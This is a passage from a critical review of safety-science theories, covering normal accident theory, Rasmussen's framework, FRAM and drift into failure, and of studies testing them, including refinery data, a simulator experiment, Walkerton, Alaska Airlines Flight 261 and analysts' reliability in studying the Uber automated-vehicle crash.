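Comparing plants within one industry avoids much of this problem, since all refineries heat flammable liquids. But the researcher needs a way to score each plant's complexity and coupling, and Perrow's definitions are too loose to provide one.

Wolf devised a scoring method in his doctoral research, completed in 2000, on 36 refineries that operated between 1992 and 1997. Sammarco, a mining-safety engineer who later ran a test of his own, gives the details in his thesis. Wolf treated a refinery as a set of process units joined by pipes. The points where they connect are nodes, and at each node the staff monitor and control parameters such as flow, pressure and temperature. Wolf counted the states that each parameter could be in, then multiplied all the counts together:

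C = ∏ᵢ ∏ⱼ ∏ₖ Qᵢⱼₖ

Here Qᵢⱼₖ is the number of possible states of parameter k at node j of process i, and C is the largest number of states the whole refinery could be in. A node with three parameters, each of which can be low, normal or high, has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible states. Two such nodes together have 729, and ten have about 206 trillion. Wolf used the index only to rank refineries, so its absolute size doesn't matter.

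He judged coupling by the type of manufacturing process. He classed continuous processes as tightly coupled because they run in a fixed order with little slack, and semi-continuous and batch processes as looser because they leave more freedom over timing and sequence. Refineries that combined high complexity with tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous materials, and more fires and explosions.

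Wolf's result supports Perrow. It is not circular, because Wolf scored the plants by how they worked, without using their accident records. But he may not have measured what Perrow meant by complexity.

If every parameter has three possible states, the index is 3 raised to the power of the number of parameters. Ranking refineries by the index then gives the same order as ranking them by how many parameters they have, which is close to ranking them by size. Large refineries have more pumps, seals and valves that can leak. If each process unit averages 0.2 releases a year, a refinery with ten units will average two a year and a refinery with two units will average 0.4. Size alone can explain this fivefold difference, without any unexpected interactions.

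Sammarco doesn't mention any adjustment for refinery size when describing the study. A researcher could adjust for it by counting releases per process unit or per barrel of oil. Another option is the oil industry's Nelson complexity index, which weights each unit's relative construction cost by the ratio of its capacity to the refinery's basic distillation capacity. Doubling every unit's capacity leaves the index unchanged, so it separates sophistication from size. However, it measures how expensive the equipment is, not how the parts interact.

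Wolf's formula also has no term for the pattern of connections. Ten nodes in a single line get the same score as ten nodes that all feed one another, if their parameters are the same. Perrow's distinction between an assembly line and a nuclear plant depends on that difference.

Wolf's outcomes also mix system accidents with other accidents. A leak from a corroded pipe counts as a release, and so does a leak caused by several failures that nobody expected to interact. Perrow thinks the first kind is far more common everywhere. Wolf's result is therefore evidence that complex, tightly coupled refineries have more accidents, but not necessarily more system accidents.

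A high count in the complex, tightly coupled group also does not show that the combination matters. If simple, loosely coupled refineries averaged one release a year, and complexity and tight coupling each added one, refineries with both properties would average three, the highest of any group, even without any interaction between the two. Perrow's argument implies an average above three, because he thinks tight coupling takes away the time people need to understand a complex failure. A test of his theory has to compare all four groups and look for that excess.

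Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, studied a larger sample of 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997 and used a different indicator of coupling, the resources available to each refinery. He found a statistically significant relationship between these resources and the number of accidental releases of hazardous substances (p = .01). If the two were unrelated, a link at least this strong would appear in about one sample in a hundred. Wolf suggested that tight coupling may come from managers' decisions under budget pressure as well as from the manufacturing process.

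That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Perrow's theory. If managers can tighten a system by cutting its budget, they can presumably loosen it by restoring the money, so the accident rate depends on management more than his theory allows. A refinery that is short of money may also postpone repairs and training, which would cause releases whether or not the refinery was tightly coupled. Hopkins, who blames management failures for Three Mile Island, would expect the same result, and so would Rasmussen, whose account of accidents begins with people saving money. Wolf's title therefore overstates the finding, which fits normal accident theory but does not favour it over its rivals.

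### A lighting controller

Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, measured the connections that Wolf's index leaves out. He took up the problem because mining machines had moved or started unexpectedly. He had counted 11 computer-related mining incidents in the United States between 1995 and 2001, and 71 in Australia. In an example from his thesis, a worker switches a machine from automatic to manual to clear a jam, then switches it back. The machine resumes, as designed, from where it was in automatic mode, and its moving parts injure the worker, who expected it to carry on from its last manual position.

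Sammarco drew a system's requirements as a graph, with a node for each variable and an arrow between two nodes when one depends on the other. One of his measures was cyclomatic complexity, which software engineers use to count the independent paths through a program. It equals e − n + 2, where e is the number of arrows and n is the number of nodes. Four nodes in a line have three arrows, so their cyclomatic complexity is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, which means there is only one path. With seven arrows among the same four nodes, it is 7 − 4 + 2 = 5. Wolf's index would score the two graphs equally if their nodes had the same possible states.

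Sammarco chose 15 measures to represent three signs of interactive complexity from Perrow's lists: interconnections, single components that affect several others, and multiple control parameters. He did not test coupling.

He then recruited 32 volunteers from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, mostly technical staff, to operate a computer simulation of an office lighting controller. The controller adjusted the lamps to the daylight and changed the lighting when the room had been empty for a while, and the user could override it with buttons. Each volunteer did three tasks with a complex version and the same three with a simpler one. Half the volunteers followed one order and half another, so that practice or tiredness would not favour either version.

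After each task the volunteers rated, from 1 to 5, how easily they could predict what the system would do, how well they could see what state it was in, and how usable it was. Observers who did not know the purpose of the study took notes. Sammarco converted these notes into scores and gave them a weight of 30 per cent when combining them with the ratings. He discarded the answers of four volunteers, who had given long runs of top marks that did not match what the observers saw. The table shows the median scores, with the complex version first in each pair.

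| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Predictability** | 2.42 / 4.38 | 2.50 / 4.67 | 2.64 / 4.95 |
| **Observability** | 3.79 / 4.38 | 3.99 / 4.60 | 4.14 / 5.00 |
| **Usability** | 3.75 / 4.67 | 4.00 / 4.50 | 4.04 / 4.25 |

People rated the complex version about two points harder to predict on a five-point scale. The other differences were smaller, although all three were statistically significant. This agrees with Perrow's claim that complex systems behave in ways their operators do not expect. The crossover design makes the comparison fairly well controlled, but it covers only this one device.

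Sammarco also tested which of his 15 measures correlated with the ratings. Five passed his threshold, a correlation above 0.25 in an analysis that related all the measures to all the ratings at once. A form of cyclomatic complexity had the highest correlation, at 0.54, and the other four were between 0.27 and 0.32. The threshold was low, since a correlation of 0.25 corresponds to about six per cent of shared variation. Two versions and three tasks also give at most six sets of values for the measures, however many people take part, which is too few to tell which aspect of complexity confused the volunteers.

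The bigger limitation is that the study measured perceptions rather than accidents. Poor predictability might well lead to mistakes, and the mining example shows how a mistake could injure someone, but Sammarco did not test whether systems with higher scores injured more people. He acknowledged that the scores alone could not be used to predict outcomes and that the five measures might not work for other systems.

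### Does slack protect?

Tests have found less support for the role of coupling than for that of complexity. *Mitigating supply chain disruptions* (Marley, Ward and Hill, 2014) used logistic regression to estimate how various conditions at a steel processing plant changed the odds of a disruption at a customer's site. Reducing interactive complexity appeared to make disruptions less likely. Holding a large inventory, which should loosen coupling, did not significantly protect customers and may have made disruptions more likely.

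A stock of spare steel is an obvious form of slack, so Perrow's theory implies fewer disruptions where stocks are high. Marley and colleagues suggest that low stocks make problems visible, so that people fix them. Managers may instead have stocked up where they already expected trouble, in which case high inventory would go with disruptions without causing them. A late delivery of steel is also very different from a nuclear accident. Still, the finding deserves attention because it goes against half of the theory, especially as the researchers started from that theory.

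Wolf treated scarce resources as a sign of tight coupling and found that resources mattered, while Marley and colleagues treated inventory as slack and found that it did not help. These results don't contradict each other, because money and inventory are different kinds of slack. Leveson and colleagues note that engineers distinguish several types of coupling, including time, control, data and structural coupling, and that Perrow's theory lumps them together. A refinery might have plenty of cash and still have only seconds to respond to a rise in pressure. As long as each study picks its own measure of coupling, we learn little about the theory from a negative result, since a defender can always say that the researchers measured the wrong kind of slack.

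### The largest nuclear losses

Testing the approach that systemic theories criticise can also provide evidence about those theories. Nuclear engineers estimate risk with probabilistic safety assessment (PSA). They list the faults that could start an accident, trace the sequences of failures that could follow, and work out the probability and damage of each sequence. If the important interactions are the ones nobody anticipated, as Perrow says, these calculations should leave out some of the worst accidents.

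*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compared the losses that PSA predicts for one nuclear plant in one year with losses in historical records. The predicted chance of a loss falls rapidly beyond $1 billion, but in the records it falls much more slowly. The recorded losses follow a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 and no apparent upper limit, so a loss above $10 billion is about a fifth as likely as one above $1 billion.

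The gap is a serious problem for anyone who relies on PSA to rule out very large losses, but it does not show that interactive complexity explains those losses. The records combine plants of different ages and designs, whereas an assessment covers one plant. Engineers may also have underestimated ordinary faults, outside events such as floods, or the cost of the damage. Downer's theory predicts expensive surprises too, since he expects some well-founded engineering beliefs, even those about a simple part, to be false.

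### Rasmussen's framework

Rasmussen's theory has been tested differently. Besides migration toward the boundary of safe performance, his framework includes a process that *Designing System Reforms* calls vertical integration. Decisions at the top should shape what happens at the bottom, and information from the bottom should inform those decisions.

The best-documented test concerns Walkerton, a town of 4,800 people in Ontario. In May 2000, *E. coli* contaminated its drinking water. Seven people died and 2,300 fell ill. A public inquiry produced a 700-page report, and researchers found that the causes in it closely matched what Rasmussen's framework predicts. The causes included physical conditions, unsafe practices by individual workers, poor oversight by local government and the provincial regulator, and budget cuts by the province. Some of the contributing pressures went back 20 years,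 and the people involved had received little feedback about how those pressures were affecting safety.

Cassano-Piche and colleagues ran a similar test on bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a cattle disease that spread among British herds through contaminated feed and later killed people who ate infected beef. *Designing System Reforms* cites their work for the claim that a lack of vertical integration can lead to accidents.

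Either of two findings by the Walkerton inquiry would have contradicted Rasmussen's framework. The inquiry could have found that safe practices had held steady for years and that one unforeseeable event overwhelmed them. It could also have found that officials received clear warnings in good time, understood them and acted, and that the water became contaminated anyway. The framework is therefore not compatible with every conceivable accident.

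The prediction that many levels of society contributed is much harder to refute. A comprehensive inquiry into a public water supply will examine the regulator and the government, and will almost certainly find something they could have done better. An inquiry that searched every level and found fault with only one would have counted against Rasmussen's framework. A test based on an inquiry's report also depends on the inquiry's choices about where to look and when to stop.

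Like the investigators Perrow criticised, the researchers did not compare Walkerton with towns without an outbreak. The province's budget cuts presumably affected many other places, most of which had no outbreak. If 90 per cent of towns with an outbreak had suffered cuts and weakened oversight, but so had 90 per cent of towns without one, the cuts could not explain why the outbreak happened in Walkerton rather than elsewhere, even if it would not have happened without them.

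A stronger test would begin before any outbreak. Researchers could track the financial pressure on a hundred water utilities, how closely staff followed chlorination procedures, and how quickly bad test results reached someone with the power to act. Rasmussen's theory implies that practice should deteriorate fastest, and contamination should be more common, where pressure is high and feedback is poor. If practice stayed the same or improved there, researchers would have evidence against the theory without waiting for an outbreak.

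### The claims that remain untested

The refinery studies test whether complexity and signs of tight coupling are associated with more accidents, and the lighting experiment tests whether complexity makes a system harder to predict. The results favour Perrow, but they don't test his argument that an organisation cannot be centralised and decentralised at once, which is his reason for thinking that good management won't solve the problem. Testing that argument would require comparing plants of similar design that divide authority differently. The Walkerton study shows that Rasmussen's framework can be used to organise the history of a disaster, but it doesn't show that migration makes disasters more likely.

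Perrow's main claim, which is about system accidents, is harder to test because he expects them to be rare. Suppose researchers followed 70 refineries for five years, each refinery had two accidents a year, and one accident in fifty was a system accident. They would record 700 accidents, but only 14 system accidents to divide among the four combinations of complexity and coupling, which is too few for a reliable comparison. They would need several times as many plants or years, or to include near misses. They would also need people to classify each event without knowing how complex the plant was.

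## Do functional resonance and drift explain any outcome?

Researchers can compare normal accident theory with counts of accidents. This kind of comparison is harder for the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) and for "drift into failure", the related idea that organisations slide slowly toward danger, because analysts mostly use them to understand one accident or one kind of work. Critics suspect that both would fit the day before the accident, when nothing had gone wrong, equally well.

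### A FRAM analysis of cup noodles

Hollnagel's (2018) user guide, *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, teaches the method with a pot of instant noodles. The instructions on the lid are to open it halfway, pour in boiling water up to a line, close the lid and weigh it down, wait two to three minutes, and stir. The analyst first turns these instructions into functions, which are the things that somebody or something has to do. Each function has up to six aspects.

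| Aspect | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Input** | What the function transforms, or what starts it | Noodles covered with boiling water, which start the waiting |
| **Output** | What the function produces | Tender noodles, from the waiting |
| **Precondition** | What must be true before the function can start | A half-open lid, before the pouring |
| **Resource** | What the function needs or uses up while it runs | A clock, for the waiting |
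| **Control** | What guides or regulates the function | Guidance on how far to fill the cup, for the pouring |
| **Time** | When the function must happen, or for how long | Two to three minutes, for the waiting |

Every aspect of a function under study, except its outputs, has to be the output of another function. In Hollnagel's noodle model, the "two to three minutes" has to be the output of a function, so the analyst adds one for reading the instructions. Boiling the water becomes a function too. To keep the model from growing indefinitely, the analyst treats some functions as background, which means assuming that they stay stable during the activity. The finished model has four foreground and five background functions.

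The analyst then describes how each output might vary. It can come too early, on time, too late or not at all, and it can be precise, acceptable or imprecise. Unless there is reason not to, the analyst assumes that machines are stable, that people vary quickly and widely, and that organisations vary slowly but widely.

Hollnagel takes the noodle example no further, but we can imagine the remaining steps. Suppose the phone rings just after the kettle boils, so the water cools a little. The cook then pours it to slightly below the line and, being hungry, waits only two minutes. Any one of these variations would have left the noodles edible, but together they leave them hard, an effect called functional resonance. Variations can also cancel out, as when a cook notices that the water has cooled and waits longer. Finally, the analyst recommends ways to reduce harmful variation or encourage useful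 variation, such as tasting a noodle before stirring.

The guide covers how to find resonance in much less detail than how to draw the model. For a hospital process, Hollnagel suggests looking for functions with many connections, such as checking a patient's identity, which has five connections to earlier functions and three to later ones. The analyst must then do a detailed analysis by hand to establish whether the variations could combine.

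The procedure is based on four principles: equivalence, approximate adjustment, functional resonance and emergence. Equivalence is the claim that success and failure arise in the same way. Emergence means that variations can combine to produce an outcome even when no part has malfunctioned.

### What a finding of variability is worth

Suppose an analyst would find variability of this kind in 95 per cent of accidents and on 90 per cent of uneventful days. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, which is the number by which the finding multiplies the odds that a given day ended in an accident. If one day in 1,000 has an accident, finding variability raises the chance from 0.1 per cent to about 0.106 per cent, so it barely helps to distinguish accident days from uneventful ones. By contrast, a factor present in 60 per cent of accidents and on 3 per cent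 of uneventful days has a ratio of 20, and finding it would raise the chance to about 2 per cent.

Adding more weak findings hardly helps. Ten independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.06, together multiply the odds by only about 1.8.

The figures of 95 and 90 per cent are invented, but the principle of equivalence implies that the real ones are close together. If the same adjustments produce both success and failure, they should be about equally common on days with and without accidents. Even if the ratio is low, the adjustments, like the budget cuts before the Walkerton outbreak, may have been necessary for the accident without explaining why it happened on that day rather than another.

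A defender of FRAM can answer that the difference lies in the combination. This is a good answer if the analyst names the combination in advance. Suppose that each function in a system is off on 20 per cent of days, independently of the others. Three particular functions will all be off on 0.8 per cent of days, so if that combination preceded every accident, its likelihood ratio would be 125. But an analyst who starts from the accident can pick any three. Luijcks, Bazuin and colleagues (2026), in *Building a functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) in healthcare*, found an average of about 23 functions in the diagrams they reviewed. With 23 such functions, at least three are off on 87 per cent of ordinary days, so the likelihood ratio for finding any three off can't exceed about 1.15.

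Knowledge of the outcome also makes the chosen combination look more convincing than it should. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments on hindsight bias, the tendency, once we know that an event happened, to think it was more predictable than it was. In one experiment, participants read an account of the fighting between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, without its ending. Fischhoff told one group nothing more and gave each of the other groups a different ending: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the account.

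People who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a probability of about 34 per cent, while people who believed it had happened gave it 57 per cent. For a Gurkha victory the figures were 21 and 38 per cent. Which facts in the account participants thought mattered also depended on the ending they had heard. In another experiment Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and their estimates were still too high.

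The same account seemed to point to four incompatible endings. A FRAM analyst who works backwards from an accident risks the same mistake in at least two places. First, the analyst puts a function in the foreground if its variability might affect the outcome, which the analyst already knows. Second, an output counts as precise if it meets the requirements of the next function, so an analyst who knows that the next function went wrong will be tempted to call the output imprecise.

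Hollnagel's guide offers some protection against this. He advises analysts to first model the activity as it normally goes, ask workers about their routines rather than about successes and failures, and describe how outputs could vary before considering a particular scenario. They can then ask why this case differed from the many that went well, which is the question critics want answered. But analysts who follow these steps after an accident still know the outcome.

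Researchers could find out how much that matters with a blind test. They would collect pairs of records from the same workplace, one from an accident day and one from an ordinary day, cut both off before the outcome, and ask FRAM analysts which day had the accident. An analyst who guessed would have about a 2 per cent chance of getting at least 15 pairs out of 20 right.

### Drift into failure

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker developed Rasmussen's idea of migration toward the boundary to explain how very safe organisations come to have accidents. *Why we need new accident models* defines drift into failure as a slow, incremental movement toward the edge of safe operation, driven by scarcity and competition. Dekker's main example is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, an MD-80 airliner that crashed into the Pacific in 2000.

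A long screw turning inside a nut moved the aircraft's horizontal tail up and down. Without grease the thread wears away, and if the thread fails, the pilots can't control the aircraft. Mechanics greased the screw and periodically measured how loose it had become. Over the years they did both jobs less often, and the table shows the intervals in approximate flight hours.

| | Manufacturer's early advice | 1985 | 1988 | 1996 |
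|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Greasing** | 300–350 | 700 | 1,000 | 2,550 |
| **Wear check** | 3,600 | 5,000 | 6,400 | 9,550 |

Dekker argues that every extension made sense to the people who approved it. Each was a small step from the last, saved measurable time and money, and followed a period without problems. The regulator agreed to the changes in the wear checks. Nobody broke a rule, and everyone took the lack of problems as evidence that the new interval was safe.

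The drift account does badly on the likelihood-ratio test. Dekker writes that all open systems are "continually adrift inside their safety envelopes". If so, drift is present in every organisation, whether or not it has accidents, and its likelihood ratio is exactly 1.

Drift is also hard to tell apart from learning. Manufacturers set the first maintenance intervals before anyone has much experience with an aircraft, and Dekker accepts that people then have to revise them. Some longer intervals will be safe. He rightly warns that success doesn't prove safety, but this lets a defender of drift attribute a year without accidents to luck and count a crash as confirmation. Near misses may not settle the matter either. Dekker thinks that in very safe systems accidents follow normal work instead of reportable incidents. The mechanics who greased the screw at night, from a lift, through an opening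 barely wide enough for one hand, had no reason to report this because they always did it that way.

Parts of the account could still be false. It implies that the margin shrinks in small steps, that saving money drives those steps, and that people rely on the absence of trouble instead of measuring the danger. An airline that had extended the interval from 300 to 2,550 hours in one step, or only after tracking wear across its fleet, would not fit. Alaska Airlines fits the last of these claims fairly well, since nobody required its mechanics to record the wear they measured.

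The screw recovered from the sea bed showed no sign of adequate greasing at the last scheduled interval, so somebody may have missed the job or done it badly. An event-chain investigator would start there, and the detail gives some support to that older kind of explanation. But drift helps to explain why one missed job mattered so much. Missing one greasing would have left the screw without fresh grease for about 600 hours at the original interval, but for more than 5,000 by 1996. A researcher could check this by comparing worn screws across airlines with different intervals, although the result would be evidence about grease more than about how organisations make decisions.

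### The dispute over situation awareness

In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Dekker and Hollnagel themselves accused other researchers of offering explanations that nobody can test. They criticised popular concepts in the study of human error, such as complacency and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening around them and what is likely to happen next). They objected that such concepts replace one thing that needs explaining with another, are applied to cases they were never meant for, and cannot be falsified. For example, an investigator may conclude that a crew who flew into a mountain had lost situation awareness, when the only evidence for the loss is the crash itself.

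Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that situation awareness had a large experimental literature behind it and that researchers could measure it separately from performance. For instance, an experimenter can freeze a flight simulator, blank the displays and ask the pilot where the other aircraft are. The pilot might still land safely after answering badly, or crash after answering well. If the answers did not help predict how well pilots flew, that would count against the concept.

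This is a good defence of situation awareness in the laboratory, but a weaker one in accident investigation, because nobody freezes a real cockpit shortly before a crash. An investigator who infers the lost awareness from the crash is still arguing in a circle. Functional resonance and drift should have to meet the standard that Dekker and Hollnagel applied to others, which requires a way to detect them without knowing the outcome.

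### Leveson's critique and the method without a model

Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, doubts that functional resonance is defined well enough for anyone to detect it. Physics formally defines resonance as a system vibrating with increasing amplitude at certain frequencies. In the two Hollnagel books she reviewed, Leveson found neither a formal definition of functional resonance nor a real accident explained by it. Hollnagel's guide defines the term in words, as the noticeable variability that can arise when several approximate adjustments coincide. But the definition has no threshold for "noticeable", and an analyst can't use it to calculate which adjustments will amplify each other.

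Her other main objection is that a FRAM diagram is a description of what a system does, not an analysis of it. Engineers would call it a specification, and they analyse a specification to learn more about the system, such as how it could become dangerous. She finds FRAM almost identical to a 1960s diagramming technique that used rectangles instead of hexagons and proved practical only for fairly simple processes. In theory, one could analyse a FRAM diagram by generating every state the system could be in, but a specification that Leveson's group wrote for an aircraft collision-avoidance system had at least 10⁴⁰ states.

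Leveson acknowledges that she has no experience with FRAM and says she could find no published example of its use on a complex real system. But in *Framing the FRAM*, Patriarca, Di Gravio and colleagues reviewed 193 documents about the method. Most of these applied it, and aviation was the most common subject.

Leveson's counterexamples are harder to answer. When a car's brakes fail because fluid has leaked out, or a tank bursts because moisture has corroded the metal, the accident doesn't seem to come from people's approximate adjustments. Hollnagel allows that equipment can vary through wear or poor maintenance, so an analyst could extend the model to include the garage and look for an adjustment there. The principle would still hold, but only because the analyst could keep extending the model until an adjustment turned up. Her objection that resonance can't explain some accidents therefore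 applies if the model's boundary is fixed, while other critics' objection that it can explain all of them applies if the analyst can move the boundary.

Hollnagel says that FRAM is a method and assumes nothing about causes. In his guide he calls it a "method-sine-model", a method without a model. Leveson thinks this makes no technical sense, since engineers can calculate the lift of a wing only because they have a theory of flight. She also regards Hollnagel's four principles as a model, though not a well-defined one.

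Hollnagel writes that FRAM provides neither an analysis of what happened nor an explanation of it, and "certainly not an explanation in terms of causes". *FRAM Methodology Developments*, a page on the method's official site, calls a FRAM model "merely a systematic description of key functions". This position protects FRAM from the charge of being unfalsifiable, but an investigator who accepts it can't cite a FRAM diagram as the reason for an accident. The investigator can still use the diagram to suggest what to look into.

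Hollnagel does not always hold to this. Elsewhere in the guide he writes that a FRAM model can explain how everyday adjustments lead to unexpected results. Hollnagel and Clay-Williams, in *Modelling complex socio-technical systems*, also say that a model should be more than a diagram and that users should be able to analyse and manipulate it. On that point they agree with Leveson about what a model is for. The remaining question is whether anyone has analysed a FRAM model in a way that could show it to be wrong.

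### Testing the connections

A FRAM diagram contains claims that might be false. A line from one function to another means that variation in the first can affect the second. Grabbe, Arifagic and Bengler (2022), in *Assessing the reliability and validity of an FRAM model*, tested some of these claims in a driving simulator, using an existing model of how drivers overtake on a country road.

The model had 285 functions, 210 of them in the foreground. Grabbe and colleagues could manipulate only two, the behaviour of the car in front and that of the oncoming cars. Forty people drove nine times each. In some runs the car in front weaved and braked abruptly, in others the oncoming cars drove at 120 km/h instead of 100, and in the rest both behaved normally. Each driver met all three situations in ordinary conditions, behind a truck, and in fog and rain. Half the drivers also had a countdown on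 the display, to put them under time pressure.

The researchers then checked whether the driver's own functions, such as judging a gap or keeping in lane, changed when the model predicted they would. They used measurements such as speed and distance for some functions and drivers' self-ratings for others. The table gives the results for ordinary conditions without time pressure.

| | Car in front manipulated | Oncoming cars manipulated |
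|---|---|---|
| **Change predicted and found** | 22 | 5 |
| **Change predicted, none found** | 1 | 3 |
| **No change predicted, but one found** | 5 | 4 |
| **No change predicted, none found** | 0 | 3 |
| **Correct predictions** | 79% | 53% |

Grabbe and colleagues had set 70 per cent as sufficient, so the model passed for the car in front and failed for the oncoming cars. The pass is weaker evidence than it looks, because predicting that every function would change would have been right 96 per cent of the time for the car in front, which is better than the model did. The same prediction would also have beaten the model for the oncoming cars, at 60 per cent. For the car in front, the model predicted that five functions would stay the same, and all five changed.

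Researchers who validate such methods often use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect prediction and about 0 for guessing. Grabbe and colleagues chose not to, partly because they thought it too harsh for such a large model. The counts in the table give coefficients of −0.09 and 0.05.

Flaws in the experiment may partly explain this result. The researchers judged whether a function had changed by comparing the absolute difference between two runs by the same driver with a range based on the uncertainty in the group's average. Ordinary variation in a person's driving might exceed that range, in which case the test would find changes almost everywhere. Grabbe and colleagues acknowledge that repeating the normal runs would have shown how much variation to expect. The countdown also doesn't seem to have increased time pressure, since the drivers who had it reported feeling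 slightly less pressure than the others.

Accuracy for the oncoming cars fell to 27 per cent when there was a truck in front and no time pressure. Grabbe and colleagues are not surprised by such failures, because they think a FRAM model can only be valid for the conditions it describes and analysts have to adapt it when those change. That is reasonable for a description, but it rules out using the model to forecast outcomes in conditions nobody has studied. They conclude that tests like theirs can calibrate a FRAM model but can't validate it, and they advise against using the approach for final decisions on approving safety-critical designs. Still, the study identified 13 functions whose connections needed correcting, so at least some of what a FRAM diagram implies can be checked and found wrong.

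### Putting numbers on variability

Other researchers have tried to make FRAM models produce numerical predictions. Some use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer runs the process thousands of times, varies each function at random, and counts how often the variations combine to produce a bad outcome. An analyst could then predict that water that was too cool and a wait that was too short would together spoil 2 per cent of cups, and test the prediction by counting spoiled cups. *FRAM Methodology Developments* also lists work with Bayesian networks, which calculate how the probability of one event depends on others, and with formal checks, which can show that a model is complete but not that it matches the way the work is done.

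Slater and Hill (2025), in *An “Intelligent” FMV (FRAM Model Visualiser)*, report that many engineers won't take FRAM seriously without numbers, while human factors specialists tend to see no need for them. Their software treats a function rather like an artificial neuron. It calculates the probability that a function delivers its output by multiplying the probability that everything the function needs is present by the probability that the function then works. Suppose a function needs three things, each independently available 95 per cent of the time, and works 95 per cent of the time when it has all three. It will deliver its output about 81 per cent of the time. Slater and Hill demonstrate the calculation on a system of four safety barriers.

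A prediction of 81 per cent could turn out to be wrong, which makes it an improvement on a diagram with no numbers. But an analyst who assumes that functions vary independently leaves out the most important part of functional resonance, which is that variations affect one another. To include these effects, the analyst must estimate how likely each function is to vary when others already have, and there may be no data for rare combinations. Hollnagel says that FRAM remains mostly qualitative because there is no generally accepted way to express variability numerically.

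Most users do not reach this difficulty. Luijcks and colleagues reviewed 68 studies that applied FRAM to healthcare and counted a step as reported if the study covered at least one aspect of it. Even so, only 45 studies described how functions might vary, 30 reported on how the variations combine, and 20 covered all four steps. Only 21 described functional resonance, meaning how combined variability could lead to an unexpected outcome.

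The studies also used "variability" in different senses. Some used it for variation within a function, others for the effect of one function on another, and a dozen had other definitions. Slater's *A Standardised Reporting System for FRAM* proposes a standard reporting tool to make applications more consistent. Sujan, Pickup and colleagues (2023) take a more relaxed view in *Operationalising FRAM in Healthcare*, describing FRAM as a family of approaches, some computational and others meant to prompt reflection.

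Luijcks and colleagues suggest that a study may not need the later steps if it only aims to understand how people work. Such a study doesn't try to explain an outcome, so it isn't open to the objection that it could explain any outcome. The objection applies when an investigator draws the diagram after an accident, finds several variations and reports them as the explanation without checking how often they had occurred together harmlessly.

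## Do analysts using the same method find the same causes?

If two trained analysts apply the same method to the same evidence and report different causes, the method has done little to constrain their answers. An organisation that acts on one report may pay for changes the other analyst would not have recommended. Agreement doesn't prove the causes are right, since analysts can make the same mistake.

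*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) lists only three earlier studies of how consistent or accurate systemic accident analysis methods are.

### Scoring an analysis

Suppose an analyst has a list of 100 factors that might have contributed to an accident. Experts pick 40 of them, and the analyst picks 35, including 20 of the experts' 40. That makes 20 hits, 15 false alarms (factors only the analyst picked), 20 misses (factors only the experts picked) and 45 correct rejections (factors nobody picked). The analyst and the experts agree about 65 of the 100 factors, but somebody who picked 35 at random would agree with the experts about 53 on average.

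The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which came out near zero for the FRAM model of overtaking, allows for this. With H for hits, FA for false alarms, M for misses and CR for correct rejections, the formula is:

MCC = (H × CR − FA × M) / √[(H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M)]

In the example, this is (20 × 45 − 15 × 20) / √(35 × 40 × 60 × 65) = 600 / 2,337, or about 0.26. Researchers who test accident analysis methods treat 0.2 as weak, 0.5 as moderate and 0.8 as strong.

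The score also depends on which other factors are on the list. If we added 900 absurd factors that both the analyst and the experts rejected, the score would rise from 0.26 to 0.52, although the analyst would have found nothing new.

### The Uber crash

*Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2021) compared safety practitioners' analyses with an expert analysis. It tested AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet, a newer method in which the analyst attaches contributing factors to a network of tasks. All three methods had weak to moderate scores, below the 0.8 the researchers considered acceptable, and the researchers judged the methods' validity unsatisfactory.

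*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* describes a follow-up that used the same procedure to test whether analysts agreed with one another and with their own earlier analyses. Thirty practitioners and researchers in Queensland analysed a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which an automated Volvo operated by Uber killed a pedestrian. For each method, they trained, practised for half an hour on the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, and then spent an hour alone applying the method to the Uber crash. They repeated all of this four weeks later, for a total of 180 hours of analysis.

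The organisers supplied the causes, so the participants didn't have to find any. For AcciMap, they placed 37 factors at eight levels of the system and drew links between them. For CAST, they received a finished control structure, assigned 17 factors to its 14 control and feedback mechanisms, and classified each as a type of failure. For AcciNet, they assigned 35 factors to 19 tasks and classified those too.

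The researchers compared each person's two analyses, then compared ten participants, all with at least five years' experience, with one another. The table gives mean Matthews scores in the first row and medians in the second.

| | AcciMap | CAST | AcciNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same analyst, four weeks apart** | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| **Different analysts** | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.34 |

With CAST, analysts agreed with each other about as well as they agreed with their own analyses from a month earlier. The comparison is rough, because the ten were more experienced than the full group and the researchers used only their second attempts. Still, it suggests that the inconsistency came more from uncertainty about how to apply the categories than from lasting differences of opinion. With AcciMap, analysts agreed with themselves noticeably better than with others, so personal habits probably mattered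 more.

Disagreement on this scale also limits how accurate the analysts can be. If ten people's answers correlate with one another at 0.31 on average, they can't correlate with any standard at more than about 0.62 on average. At 0.49, the limit is about 0.74. If we treat the medians as averages, these analysts could not have averaged 0.8 with either AcciMap or CAST.

AcciMap's overall score obscures the fact that participants reproduced the links between factors worst. They placed about three-quarters of the factors at the same level both times, but only 36 per cent of their links matched. Between analysts, the figures were 57 per cent for levels and 27 per cent for links. The links make the analysis systemic because they are supposed to show how the factors interacted. Without them, an AcciMap only lists what was wrong at various levels.

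Participants may have agreed more with CAST than with AcciMap partly because the CAST task was easier. An AcciMap participant could link any two of 37 factors, which gives 666 possible pairs, whereas a CAST participant chose from a short list of mechanisms that someone else had already drawn. The researchers acknowledge that agreement would have been lower if participants had built their own control structures or investigated the crash themselves.

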